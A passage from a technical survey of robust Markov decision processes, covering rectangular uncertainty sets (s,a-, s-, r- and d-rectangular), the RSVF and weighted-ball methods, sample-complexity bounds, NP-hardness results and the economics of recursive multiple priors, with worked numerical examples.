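The other, which they call RSVF, uses the weaker condition. For a given value function and pair, the algorithm sorts the samples by the average value they imply and finds the level that all but a fraction δ/(SA) of them exceed. Any per-pair set that contains a distribution at or below this level is safe for that value function. Since the value function depends on the sets and the sets on the value function, RSVF loops:

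- It starts from a guessed value function and builds the smallest ball at each pair that is safe for it.
- It solves the robust problem with those balls, which produces a new value function.
- If the balls are safe for the new value function as well, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new function to its list and builds balls that are safe for everything on the list.

The loop may never end, so the implementation falls back on the credible regions after 100 rounds. The method also depends on the Bayesian reading of the guarantee, in which the data are given, v̂ is fixed, and only the kernel is uncertain. If the data are instead treated as random, v̂ varies with them and the argument fails.

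Russel and Petrik first tested a single state-action pair leading to five states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets. They measured the gap between the guaranteed return and the true optimal return. The gap was largest with Hoeffding balls, smaller with credible regions and smallest with RSVF. The February 2019 version of the paper also reports how often the guarantee failed, which should be about 5 per cent of the time at 95 per cent confidence. It never failed with Hoeffding balls or credible regions, and it failed 5 per cent of the time with RSVF.

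On two complete decision problems, the standard RiverSwim test and a model of a growing population that a manager can treat, RSVF again gave the tightest safe guarantees. But this time no method's guarantee ever failed, so all of them were more cautious than their stated confidence required. The contrast suggests that the extra caution comes from combining many state-action pairs. A value-directed set can be calibrated exactly at one pair, but with many pairs, the union bound and the adding of worst cases make the guarantee too cautious again. Russel and Petrik expect that moving beyond L1 balls and rectangularity would reduce this caution.

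*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) avoids relying on a single radius by describing the uncertainty with a sequence of nested sets, each with its own confidence level, so that remote possibilities count less than likely ones.

### Changing the shape of the ball

Behzadian and colleagues use the same idea to derive a bound. They define the span of a per-pair set as the largest difference in average value between any two distributions in it. The robust value falls short of the best percentile guarantee by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span of any pair's set. A set with a large volume can therefore cause little loss if it extends far only in directions that leave the average value unchanged.

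Suppose an action can lead to three states, two worth 0.25 each and one worth −1. Swapping probability between the first two doesn't change the expected value, so only the third state's probability needs a tight limit. Behzadian and colleagues therefore use a weighted L1 distance, which multiplies each state's difference in probability by a weight. In this example, their optimised weight for the third state is four times the weight for either of the others.

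In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik compute such weights from rough estimates of the value function and compare the guaranteed returns with those of ordinary balls. The table gives some of their results at 95 per cent confidence. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference in probability.

| Set | Inventory, uniform weights | Inventory, optimised weights | Cart pole, uniform weights | Cart pole, optimised weights |
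|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Bayesian | 291 | 414 | 40.48 | 47.29 |
| L1, Hoeffding | 180 | 238 | 9.14 | 45.09 |
| L∞, Hoeffding | 117 | 242 | 36.94 | 47.31 |

Every set in the table is (s,a)-rectangular. In the cart-pole problem, where the controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, reshaping the Hoeffding L1 ball raised the guarantee from 9.14 to 45.09, almost to the level of the best Bayesian set. Most of the original set's pessimism therefore came from its shape at each pair rather than from independence between pairs. The inventory problem is less clear, because the Hoeffding guarantees stay far below the Bayesian one even after reweighting. All these figures are guarantees and don't show what the policies earn.

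### Is it harder to learn a robust policy?

Another concern about size is that planning against a rectangular set may need more data than ordinary planning. Shi and colleagues answer much of this question for a fixed radius σ that the user chooses. They assume a simulator of the nominal kernel that can sample from any state-action pair, estimate the kernel from n samples of each pair, and run the robust Bellman recursion on the estimate. They ask how many samples in total are needed to bring the robust value of the resulting policy within ε of the best possible.

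Ordinary planning needs about SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to constants and logarithms. For total-variation sets the requirement is

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, σ} · ε²),

and they prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do substantially better. Robust learning is then never harder than ordinary learning. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it takes about ten times fewer samples.

For chi-squared sets, by contrast, the sample requirement is SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) when σ is about 1, which at γ = 0.99 is about 100 times the ordinary one. For very large σ, it grows in proportion to σ.

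Total variation sets need fewer samples partly because they are pessimistic. The adversary limits the spread of robust values, and when their range is about 10 instead of 100, the same ε is a much looser standard relative to that range. A low sample requirement is therefore not evidence that the set suits the problem.

In these results, the total number of samples grows in proportion to SA, so the number per state-action pair grows only logarithmically. The best earlier bounds had the total growing with S². Shi and colleagues achieve this by separating the randomness of the estimated kernel at one state from the value function it multiplies, which avoids protecting against every possible value function. This is the same saving as in the last column of the radius table, obtained without a Bayesian prior.

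*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also obtains a 1/ε² rate for policies judged by their long-run average reward. The factors for the number of states and actions depend on the uncertainty set.

### Sets designed for very large state spaces

With millions of states, or continuous ones, even a sample requirement proportional to SA is impractical, and the adversary's problem becomes hard to compute. A contamination set requires the lowest value over the whole state space, and divergence balls require a separate optimisation at each state. *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces two sets designed to avoid these computations, but they also change what the adversary can do.

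The double-sampling set starts by drawing a few next states from the nominal distribution. The adversary may then only change the weights among the states drawn. With two draws of values V1 and V2, the adversary's average is

½(V1 + V2) − δ·|V1 − V2|,

and the robust value of the action is the expectation of this over the draws. Take the action from the first section with outcomes worth 10, 6 and 2 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent draws differ by 3.28 on average, so with δ = 1/6, the setting Zhou and colleagues use, the robust value is 7.2 − 3.28/6 = 6.65. The crash state that the action never leads to has no influence, however bad it is. A total-variation ball of radius 1/6 would move that much probability to the crash and give 5.53.

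However, this set offers no protection where the nominal next state is certain, because both draws are then the same, so Zhou and colleagues had to add noise to their deterministic simulators before using it. It also requires a simulator that can be reset to any state to draw the next state twice.

Their other set uses an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in their averages over some chosen family of functions. They describe each state by a short list of numerical features and take the family of linear functions of those features with coefficients of length at most 1. The ball of radius δ then contains the distributions whose average feature vector lies within δ of the nominal one. If the value function is itself linear in the features, with coefficient vector w, the worst expected value is

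nominal average − δ·‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ leaves out the constant term. The number of features matters here, and the number of states doesn't.

The penalty δ·‖w‖ in this formula is the same for every action in every state, so if the value function is exactly linear, it lowers the guarantee without changing which action is best. The same thing happened in the three-state process when both actions had equal radii. Any robustness the method adds must then come from approximation or from the penalty's effect on training. Zhou and colleagues apply the penalty to the weights of a neural network, and they suggest that this regularisation may itself improve training, since some of their robust policies also did better than the standard ones in the unperturbed simulator.

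The formula is also exact only when δ is small and every next state has positive nominal probability, because the derivation allows negative probabilities. Deterministic simulators violate the second condition, so for them the penalty can exceed the loss any real distribution could cause.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), by other researchers, offers the set as one way to estimate robust values in problems with constraints. Zhou and colleagues keep both of their sets (s,a)-rectangular and leave s-rectangular and non-rectangular versions to future work.

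## Why is independence assumed, and how far can it be relaxed within a state?

Independence between states turns the adversary's problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which is easy to solve. Independence between actions within a state matters less, because an uncertainty set can link those actions and keep most of the convenient theory, though the best policy may then have to randomise.

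### The adversary's own decision process

For a fixed policy, Grand-Clément writes the adversary's problem as a decision process with the same states. In each state, the adversary chooses the next-state distributions for all the decision maker's actions. Its reward is the negative of the decision maker's expected reward, and the next state is drawn from the average of the chosen distributions, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Choosing a kernel is then the same as choosing a policy in this process.

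The match requires the uncertainty set to be a product over states, because a policy can combine any choice in one state with any choice in another. With such a set, the same kernel is worst from every starting state, and value iteration finds it at the usual rate. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes cut the error to under a hundredth of its initial size.

If the set is also a product over actions, the adversary minimises the value of each action separately. The worst-case value of a randomised policy is then an average of the actions' worst values, which can't exceed the highest of them. Randomising therefore can't do better than taking the action with the highest worst value, which is why (s,a)-rectangular problems have a deterministic optimal policy that doesn't depend on the starting state.

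### What a general set costs

All of this can fail when the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different states. In the earlier example of conflicting worst-case kernels, no single policy is best for every starting distribution. A decision maker who starts in either state with equal probability should gamble half the time in the second state, but one who is sure to start there should never gamble.

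For general convex sets, it is NP-hard even to decide whether one given policy's worst-case return lies below a given number. A fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a tour along one-way roads can visit each of n towns exactly once and return to the start.

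1. Make each town a state with a single action, so the decision maker has nothing to decide. Pay a reward of 1 on every visit to the starting town, including the first, and 0 elsewhere.
2. Let the uncertainty set contain every transition matrix that uses only existing roads and whose columns, as well as its rows, each sum to 1.
3. Let T be the number of steps before the process returns to the starting town. The return R satisfies R = 1 + E[γ^T]·R, so R = 1/(1 − E[γ^T]). The adversary wants T to be large.
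4. The condition on the columns makes the process spend equal time, in the long run, in every town it keeps visiting. The average of T is therefore at most n.
5. Because γ^T is a convex function of T, its average is at least γ to the power of the average of T, and so at least γ^n. The return is never below 1/(1 − γ^n), and it reaches that figure only if T always equals n.
6. Any matrix in the set is a weighted average of permutations, each of which divides the towns into closed loops. If one of these permutations had a shorter loop through the starting town, the process would sometimes return early. So the minimum is reached exactly when a full tour exists.

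With four towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.91 if there is a tour and higher if there is none. Only the condition on the columns, which ties the states together, makes the problem hard. Without it, the set is rectangular and the adversary simply steers away from the starting town, permanently if the roads allow it.

Ou and Bi give a different reduction, from the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses. Each clause becomes a state. The problem is hard because a variable must have the same value in every clause where it appears, and it becomes easy if the value can differ between clauses.

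These results concern the worst case over all uncertainty sets, and some coupled sets are tractable. Rectangular sets admit a Bellman recursion for any rewards, and a theorem discussed below with factor-based sets shows that essentially no other sets do.

### Tying the actions of one state together

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) introduced the name s-rectangular for uncertainty sets that are products over states but not necessarily over actions. Each state s has a set U(s), and each member of U(s) specifies the next-state distributions for all the actions in s. An (s,a)-rectangular set is the special case in which each U(s) is itself a product over actions.

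The optimal robust value function now satisfies

v(s) = max over d of [ min over P in U(s) of Σ_a d(a) · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a)·( r(s,a,s') + γv(s') ) ],

where d gives the probability of taking each action. The minimum now stands outside the sum over actions, so one choice by the adversary has to serve for all of them.

In the three-state process with a shared p between 0.3 and 0.7, mixing the two actions equally gave a better guarantee than the (s,a)-rectangular set allows. Ignore the discounting and look only at the first step, in which action 1 succeeds with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p. If the decision maker plays action 1 with probability x, the worst-case chance of success is

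0.5 − 0.4·|x − 0.5|.

The equal mixture guarantees 0.5, but either action alone guarantees only 0.3. Under the (s,a)-rectangular set, the most any policy can guarantee is also 0.3.

Tying a state's actions together improves the guarantee only for policies that randomise. A deterministic policy uses one action in each state, so the other rows of the kernel don't affect its return. Its robust value over an s-rectangular set is therefore the same as over that set's (s,a)-rectangular extension. As Grand-Clément notes, the need to randomise may matter in medicine, where a doctor might struggle to explain a treatment chosen by a random number generator.

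Grand-Clément proves that the decision maker never needs to mix more actions than the dimension of U(s) plus one. With one unknown parameter, two actions are enough, however many are available. The best probabilities can be irrational even when the data are whole numbers. In a two-state example, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73.

Ties do not help when the same change affects all the actions equally, as when a shared wind helped or hindered both crossings by the same amount. Ties within a state also do not link different states, so the gap in the original two-crossings example remains.

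### When does the adversary move?

*Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) distinguishes the two kinds of set by when the adversary picks the transition probabilities. The (s,a)-rectangular adversary sees the action first, while the s-rectangular adversary knows the state and the policy but must commit before the decision maker draws an action.

Whether (s,a)-rectangularity or s-rectangularity is more realistic depends on the application. Li, Wang and Si (2025) use inventory control as their example in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little, even though customers don't know what the shop ordered.

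Suppose demand is high with probability q, between 0.3 and 0.7. A large order earns 10 if demand is high and 0 if it is low. A small order earns 2 if demand is high, because customers leave disappointed, and 6 if it is low. If q can differ between the two orders, the large one earns 3 in the worst case and the small one 3.2, so the robust policy always places the small order. If q must be the same for both, placing the large order two sevenths of the time earns 4.29 for every possible q. At the nominal value, q = 0.5, the small order earns 4, the mixture 4.29 and the large order 5. Requiring the same q for both orders therefore improves both the guarantee and the nominal return, though the mixture still earns less than the large order at the nominal value.

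The (s,a)-rectangular set would be the right one if a competitor watched the shop's deliveries and responded to them.

### The set must be convex

The guarantee that a stationary policy is optimal requires U(s) to be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Grand-Clément shows that a policy with memory can outperform every stationary policy when U(s) is not convex. Suppose that p in the three-state process can only be 0 or 1. The best stationary policy is again the equal mixture, worth 2.37, while a policy with memory is worth 4.29. It picks an action at random on the first visit to s0, uses whether it reached G to identify the right action, and plays that action from then on.

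If the set also contains p = 0.5, the advantage disappears. Under that kernel the two actions are identical, so there is nothing to learn and every policy earns 2.37. Making a set convex adds kernels that may not correspond to any real environment. In this example, the added kernels don't lower the guarantee if the decision maker has to use a stationary policy, but a policy that could learn loses almost half of its guarantee. The theory of (s,a)-rectangular sets doesn't require convexity, because the adversary's best reply at each pair doesn't depend on how the decision maker mixes the actions.

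### Sharing a budget is a different kind of tie

Most algorithms for s-rectangular problems use sets that limit the total deviation from the nominal kernel, summed over a state's actions, which makes them quite different from the shared p. The adversary can put all of the allowed deviation on one action or spread it over several.

The table applies several uncertainty sets to the example with two actions, each with a nominal success probability of 0.5. Deviation is measured in total variation, which here is the change in the probability of success.

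| Set | Best guarantee from a single action | Guarantee from mixing equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each action may deviate by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One shared p between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total deviation of at most 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total deviation of at most 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At p = 0.3, one action deviates downwards by 0.2 and the other upwards by 0.2, so the budget must be at least 0.4 to cover every possible p. With a budget of 0.4, the best guarantee is 0.3, the same as under the (s,a)-rectangular set. The budget limits the size of the errors but not their direction, so it doesn't capture the fact that the two actions' errors go in opposite directions.

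S-rectangular sets are less conservative than (s,a)-rectangular sets when both are rectangular extensions of the same set, but not necessarily otherwise. Li and colleagues, for example, give a state with A actions a total budget of Aρ. Their set contains every kernel in which each action deviates by at most ρ, so its best guarantee can't be higher than that of the (s,a)-rectangular set with radius ρ. Their budget also allows demand to differ from one order size to another, so it doesn't enforce the condition in their inventory example.

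A shared budget makes more sense for sampling error. When the data for each action are separate, large errors are unlikely to occur at every action at once, so the limit on total error can be much smaller than the sum of the individual limits. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* describes sets estimated from data as the typical case where s-rectangular policies perform better.

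### Solving s-rectangular problems

Each step of value iteration now requires solving a small game in every state. Wiesemann and colleagues solved these games with general-purpose optimisation software, which limited them to small problems. Ho and colleagues (2018) found a much faster method for budgets in the L1 distance, which computes how much budget the adversary needs to push every action's value down to a given level.

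Suppose action 1 is worth 7 and loses 10 per unit of deviation, while action 2 is worth 6 and loses 5 per unit. The adversary has a total budget of 0.3 units for both actions. Lowering both to 5.5 takes 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 units, which is within the budget, but lowering them to 5 takes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which exceeds it. Repeatedly halving the interval between 5 and 5.5 leads to 5.33, which uses the whole budget and is the value of the state. The decision maker guarantees this value by playing action 1 a third of the time and action 2 two thirds of the time, so that a unit of deviation lowers the expected value equally whichever action the adversary uses it on.

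For the L1 distance, the deviation needed to lower a single action's value to a given level is a piecewise linear function of that level, because the adversary moves probability from one next state to another until the first runs out. The whole update takes time proportional to SA·log(SA) for S states and A actions. Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms were over 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on small problems, and that the speedup grew with problem size.

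A second improvement reduces the number of updates. Value iteration is slow when γ is close to 1. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and in a robust problem each evaluation requires solving the adversary's whole decision process. Stopping the evaluation early reduces this work but can make the algorithm cycle forever. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, gives a version that evaluates each policy only approximately and still converges at rate γ.

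*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* extends the approach to weighted L1 and L2 distances and to divergences such as Kullback-Leibler. Its algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary decision process. According to the paper, a rival method that replaces the adversary with a regularisation penalty is nearly as fast as ordinary planning, but it lets the worst-case "probabilities" be negative or fail to add up to 1, so its policies can be too conservative.

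Computation is thus no longer a strong reason to prefer (s,a)-rectangular sets.

### How much data does it take?

Learning is harder to analyse, because a proof has to cover every randomised policy instead of a finite list of deterministic ones. Li and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample the nominal kernel at any state-action pair. For budgets in Kullback-Leibler and related divergences, they show that a sample of size

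SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ · p_min · ε²)

is enough to estimate the optimal robust value to within ε, up to constants and logarithms. Here p_min is the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal kernel. The result holds for every radius. The best earlier bound for Kullback-Leibler sets grew with S²A², which for 1000 states and 10 actions is 10,000 times larger than SA.

The factor p_min offsets some of that improvement. If an action can lead to any of the S states, the least likely of them has probability at most 1/S, so the bound is at least S²A. The bound grows in proportion to S only if p_min stays away from zero as the problem grows, which requires that each action have few possible next states, none of them very unlikely. The upper bound also grows faster with 1/(1 − γ) than the known lower bound, which is for chi-squared sets and grows at most with 1/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.99, this makes the upper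 bound at least 100 times larger, before counting p_min.

### Rectangular beliefs in economics

Economists arrived at rectangularity by asking when a cautious person's plans stay consistent over time. In the multiple-priors model, a person holds a set of priors, or probability distributions over what may happen, and values a plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, ask when such a person is dynamically consistent. If two plans are the same up to today, and a dynamically consistent person will prefer the first tomorrow whatever they learn, they already prefer it today.

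Epstein and Schneider prove that this holds if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the person updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one prior's beliefs about the next step with other priors' beliefs about what follows. They call these borrowed beliefs "foreign" conditionals.

They illustrate the condition with an urn of red, black and green balls, where the person first learns whether the drawn ball is green. To see what goes wrong without rectangularity, suppose the urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are red and between 10 and 50 are black. One bet pays 1 if the ball is black or green, and the other pays 1 if it is red or green. The first wins with probability exactly 2/3, while the second may win with probability as low as 4/9, so the person prefers the first.

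Now suppose the person learns that the ball is not green. The chance of red is at least 30/80, or 0.375, and the chance of black is at least 10/40, or 0.25, so the person now prefers the bet that includes red. If the ball is green, both bets pay, so the choice doesn't matter. The person therefore chooses the first bet knowing that, whatever they learn, they will not prefer it afterwards and may wish they had chosen the other.

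The smallest rectangular set that contains these beliefs removes the conflict, but it combines an urn with only 10 green balls and an urn where three quarters of the non-green balls are red. The combined urn has 60 red balls, although the real urn is known to have 30. The worst-case value of the black-or-green bet is then only 1/3, so the person prefers the other bet from the start.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who developed a rival model from robust control theory, object that enlarging a set in this way can admit implausible models. This is the same objection as the one about impossible combinations in robust planning.

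The case for enlarging the set is about behaviour. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency "may be limiting", but argue that without it a theory must also explain how a person settles the conflict between what they want now and what they will want later. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the priors as the opinions of a group of experts and add experts until the set is rectangular. They recommend this to avoid sure regret, which is close to what happens to the person with the urn.

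Whether this defence applies to robust planning depends on whether the decision maker can commit to a policy. Epstein and Schneider consider settings where people can't fully commit to a future course of action. A robust Markov decision process fixes the policy at the start, and a machine can follow it without the user reconsidering it later. The main reason left for assuming that states are independent is then that the problem is otherwise hard to solve.

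## How do r-rectangular and d-rectangular sets work?

Robust planning is hard for coupled sets in general, but some forms of coupling are tractable. In the most studied form, transition probabilities depend on shared causes. For example, a patient's age, genes and habits influence every change in their health, whatever their state or treatment. A doctor who misjudges one of these influences will therefore misjudge many transition probabilities in related ways.

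### A kernel built from a few factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement describe this with a factor model, which they credit to Joel Goh and coauthors, who used it in 2014 to model how patients' health evolves. Every next-state distribution is a weighted average of the same r distributions w_1, ..., w_r, called factors:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i u_i(s,a) · w_i(s').

The weights u_i(s,a) are known, non-negative and add up to 1. Only the factors w_i are uncertain. Grand-Clément reads the formula as two random draws. The first picks factor i with probability u_i(s,a), and the second picks the next state from w_i. The current state and action affect only the first draw.

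Suppose a patient's next few months can follow a mild or a severe course. The table gives the probability of each state at the next visit and the value of being in it.

| Course | Well (worth 10) | Ill (worth 6) | In hospital (worth 0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Treating the patient leads to the mild course with probability 0.8, and waiting leads to it with probability 0.5. Treating is then worth 0.8 × 8.8 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 7.84 on average, and waiting is worth 6.4.

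Suppose doctors know the mild course well, but their distribution for the severe one could be off by 0.2 in total variation. The adversary moves 0.1 of probability from "well" and 0.1 from "ill" to "in hospital", which reduces the severe course's average to 2.4. This single change lowers the value of treating to 7.52 and of waiting to 5.6. Waiting loses more because it leads to the severe course more often.

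An uncertainty set of this kind is r-rectangular if each factor has its own set of allowed distributions and the adversary chooses from each set independently. Without that independence, the factor model would be no easier than the general problem, because one could reproduce any uncertainty set by using a separate factor for every state-action pair and linking the factors as needed. With one factor per pair and no links, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. With a single factor (r = 1), every action in every state has the same unknown next-state distribution.

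### Planning with factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement solve the robust problem with a value iteration that has two steps in each pass.

1. For each factor i, find the allowed distribution with the lowest average value of the next state, and call that average β_i.
2. For each state s, set v(s) to the maximum over actions of r(s,a) + γ Σ_i u_i(s,a)·β_i.

The numbers β_i do not depend on which action the decision maker takes or how often. As with (s,a)-rectangular sets, each action therefore has a single worst-case value, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Each pass needs r minimisations over next-state distributions instead of one for every state-action pair.

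Grand-Clément explains why this works by adding the factors to the decision process as extra states. From state s, action a leads to factor i with the known probability u_i(s,a). From factor i, the process moves to a next state drawn from the uncertain w_i, and the decision maker has nothing to choose. Each original step becomes two steps, so the discount factor becomes the square root of γ. The enlarged process is (s,a)-rectangular, so the ordinary theory applies to it, but this raises the question of whether the shared factors restrict the adversary at all.

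Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that the optimal robust policy is also the ordinary optimal policy for the worst kernel in the set, and that no other policy has a higher robust value from any starting state. A single policy and a single choice of factors stay optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

These properties also limit what the model can express. In the three-state process with a shared p, the best guarantee requires mixing the two actions. An r-rectangular set always has a deterministic optimal policy, so this process's uncertainty set cannot be r-rectangular. Its two rows reach G with probabilities p and 1 − p, so if each row were a factor, the two factors would have to move in opposite directions, but the factors in an r-rectangular set must vary independently.

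### Rewards that depend on the next state

The two-step recursion assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the worst distribution for a factor can differ between state-action pairs, but all pairs must share a single w_i.

Grand-Clément shows how much this matters even when r = 1, using an example with two states. The next state is s0 with the same unknown probability p whatever the decision maker does. One action gives a reward of −1 if the state changes and 0 otherwise. The other gives 1 if the state changes and −1 if it doesn't. At γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −3.33. A policy that uses the first transition to guess whether p is above one half, and soon afterwards starts acting on that guess permanently, guarantees −2.66.

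Computing the worst-case return of a given policy is also NP-hard in this case, even with a single action. The process is in state s with probability p(s) and moves to s' with probability p(s'), so the expected reward per step contains products p(s)·p(s') and is no longer linear in the adversary's choice. Grand-Clément treats the states as nodes in a network and sets the reward to 0 for a move between neighbours and 1 for any other move. The lowest possible average reward is then 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of states that are all neighbours of each other. Finding k is a standard NP-hard problem.

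### Where the factors come from

If the factors are unknown, one can try to extract them from the nominal kernel. Goyal and Grand-Clement write the nominal next-state distributions as the columns of a matrix, one for each state-action pair. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to look for a matrix of factors and a matrix of weights whose product is as close to the original as possible, with all entries non-negative and every column summing to 1. Their algorithm finds a local optimum, which may not be the best fit overall.

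They apply this to a machine-replacement problem with 10 states and 2 actions, which gives 20 columns. With 12 factors, the errors they report in three norms are all below 0.003.

A close fit doesn't show that the factors are real. Any kernel with 10 states can be factorised exactly into 10 factors, each leading to a different state with certainty, with the transition probabilities as weights. Other factorisations can fit just as well and produce different uncertainty sets.

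For the action from the first section, with outcomes worth 10, 6 and 2 and a possible crash worth 0, the worst-case average depends on the choice of factors. If the action's nominal distribution is itself a factor, a total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lowers the average from 7.2 to 6.2. If each outcome is its own factor with the same radius, the adversary can turn any outcome into the crash with probability 0.1, so the average falls only to 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. Both factorisations reproduce the nominal kernel exactly, so deciding which guarantee is right requires knowing what causes the transitions.

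### The linear version

The d-rectangular model adapts the idea to problems with too many states to list. It builds on the linear Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning theory that describes each state-action pair by a short vector of numbers called features. Ma, Liang and colleagues combined the two in *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022).

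A problem lasts H steps, without discounting. Each pair has d known features φ_1(s,a), ..., φ_d(s,a), which are non-negative and add up to 1. The nominal kernel and the reward are both linear in them:

P0(s'|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) · μ_i(s') and r(s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) · θ_i.

Each μ_i is a probability distribution over next states, and each θ_i is a number. Both may change from step to step, though the formulas here omit the step index. The features serve as the weights u_i, and the μ_i are the factors. The uncertainty set has a ball of radius ρ around each nominal factor, and the adversary picks one distribution from each ball independently.

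The main advantage of this set is that the worst case splits into d separate problems. Let V(s') be the value of the next state. At a given pair, the adversary wants to minimise

Σ_s' [ Σ_i φ_i(s,a) · μ_i(s') ] · V(s').

1. Changing the order of the sums gives Σ_i φ_i(s,a) · E_i[V], where E_i[V] is the average of V under factor i.
2. The features are non-negative, so lowering any E_i[V] never raises the total. The choice of one factor does not restrict the others, so the adversary can minimise each average on its own.
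3. Let m_i be the lowest value of E_i[V] over the ball around factor i. The state and action do not appear in this minimisation, so m_i is the same for every pair.
4. The worst-case average at the pair is Σ_i φ_i(s,a) · m_i. Adding the reward gives

Q(s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) · (θ_i + m_i).

Q(s,a) is the robust Q-function, the guaranteed return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It is linear in the features, so d numbers determine it for every state-action pair. If a feature could be negative, the adversary would need a high average for that factor at some pairs and a low one at others, and step 2 would fail.

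In the patient's case, treating has features (0.8, 0.2) and waiting has features (0.5, 0.5). Suppose treatment has side effects, so it earns a reward of 1 now while waiting earns 2.5. These rewards correspond to θ = (0, 5). The nominal averages of 8.8 and 4.0 become m = (8.8, 2.4), so θ + m = (8.8, 7.4).

| Action | Reward now | Nominal Q-value | Robust Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1.0 | 8.84 | 8.52 |
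| Wait | 2.5 | 8.90 | 8.10 |

The nominal policy waits, but the robust policy treats because the two courses have different radii. With the same small radius around both, the adversary could move the same probability from "well" to "in hospital" in each, and both actions would lose the same amount. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) allows each factor and step to have its own radius without changing the bound on the learning error.

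The splitting also holds when the objective includes a regularisation term on the policy, because no step depends on how V was obtained. A common term rewards randomness in the policy, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same set for such problems, with a total-variation ball around each factor.

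### Ten minimisations instead of a million

With a million state-action pairs, one backward step over an (s,a)-rectangular set requires a million minimisations, one for each pair. A d-rectangular set with d = 10 requires ten. The robust value of any pair is then a sum of ten products, which the algorithm can compute when needed, so it stores only ten numbers for each step.

Earlier linear methods solved the robust problem at each state-action pair in the data, then fitted a linear function to the answers. Ma and colleagues compared this approach with their own on a simulated financial option, using 61 features and 1,000 recorded trajectories. The earlier method took over 1,000 seconds and theirs took less than 10.

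The earlier approach can also rank actions wrongly. Ma and colleagues give an example with a single decision, where actions range from 0 to 1. Action 0 earns a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and action 1 earns one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An action a between them draws its reward from action 1's distribution with probability a and from action 0's otherwise. With a separate ball around each action's reward distribution, action 0 has a higher robust value than action 1, but the robust values are not linear in a, and the linear fit ranks action 1 higher. With balls around only the two underlying reward distributions, the robust values are exactly linear in a, so no approximation is needed.

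### Estimating factors that nobody observes

A learner only sees next states drawn from mixtures of the factors, but regression can still estimate the average next value under each factor. If the average next value is 7.84 for treating and 6.4 for waiting, then solving 0.8x + 0.2y = 7.84 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 6.4 gives averages of x = 8.8 under the first factor and y = 4.0 under the second.

For total variation, as in the first section, the worst-case average is the maximum, over a cap α, of E[min(V, α)] − ρ(α − min V). Under the nominal kernel, the average of min(V, α) is linear in the features. The algorithms therefore estimate this average for every factor by regressing the capped values of observed next states on the features, then search for the best cap for each factor separately. For the severe course, with ρ = 0.2, the best cap is 6, which gives a worst-case average of 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4.

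Finding the minimum of V over a huge state space would take a lot of computation. Liu and Xu therefore assume a fail state, such as a robot's collapse or a patient's death, that has reward 0 and cannot be left, so the minimum is 0. Like the emergency state in the inventory problem, the fail state adds impossible rows to the uncertainty set wherever an action could not cause such a failure.

The choice of distance matters more here than in planning. For Kullback-Leibler balls, the regression must estimate an average of exp(−V/β) and then take its logarithm, where β is a positive number to optimise. Liu and Xu point out that this can multiply the estimation error by a factor exponential in H. The bounds of Ma and colleagues, who use Kullback-Leibler balls, contain such a factor. Liu and Xu also report flaws in the proofs of those bounds, so the results below all use total variation.

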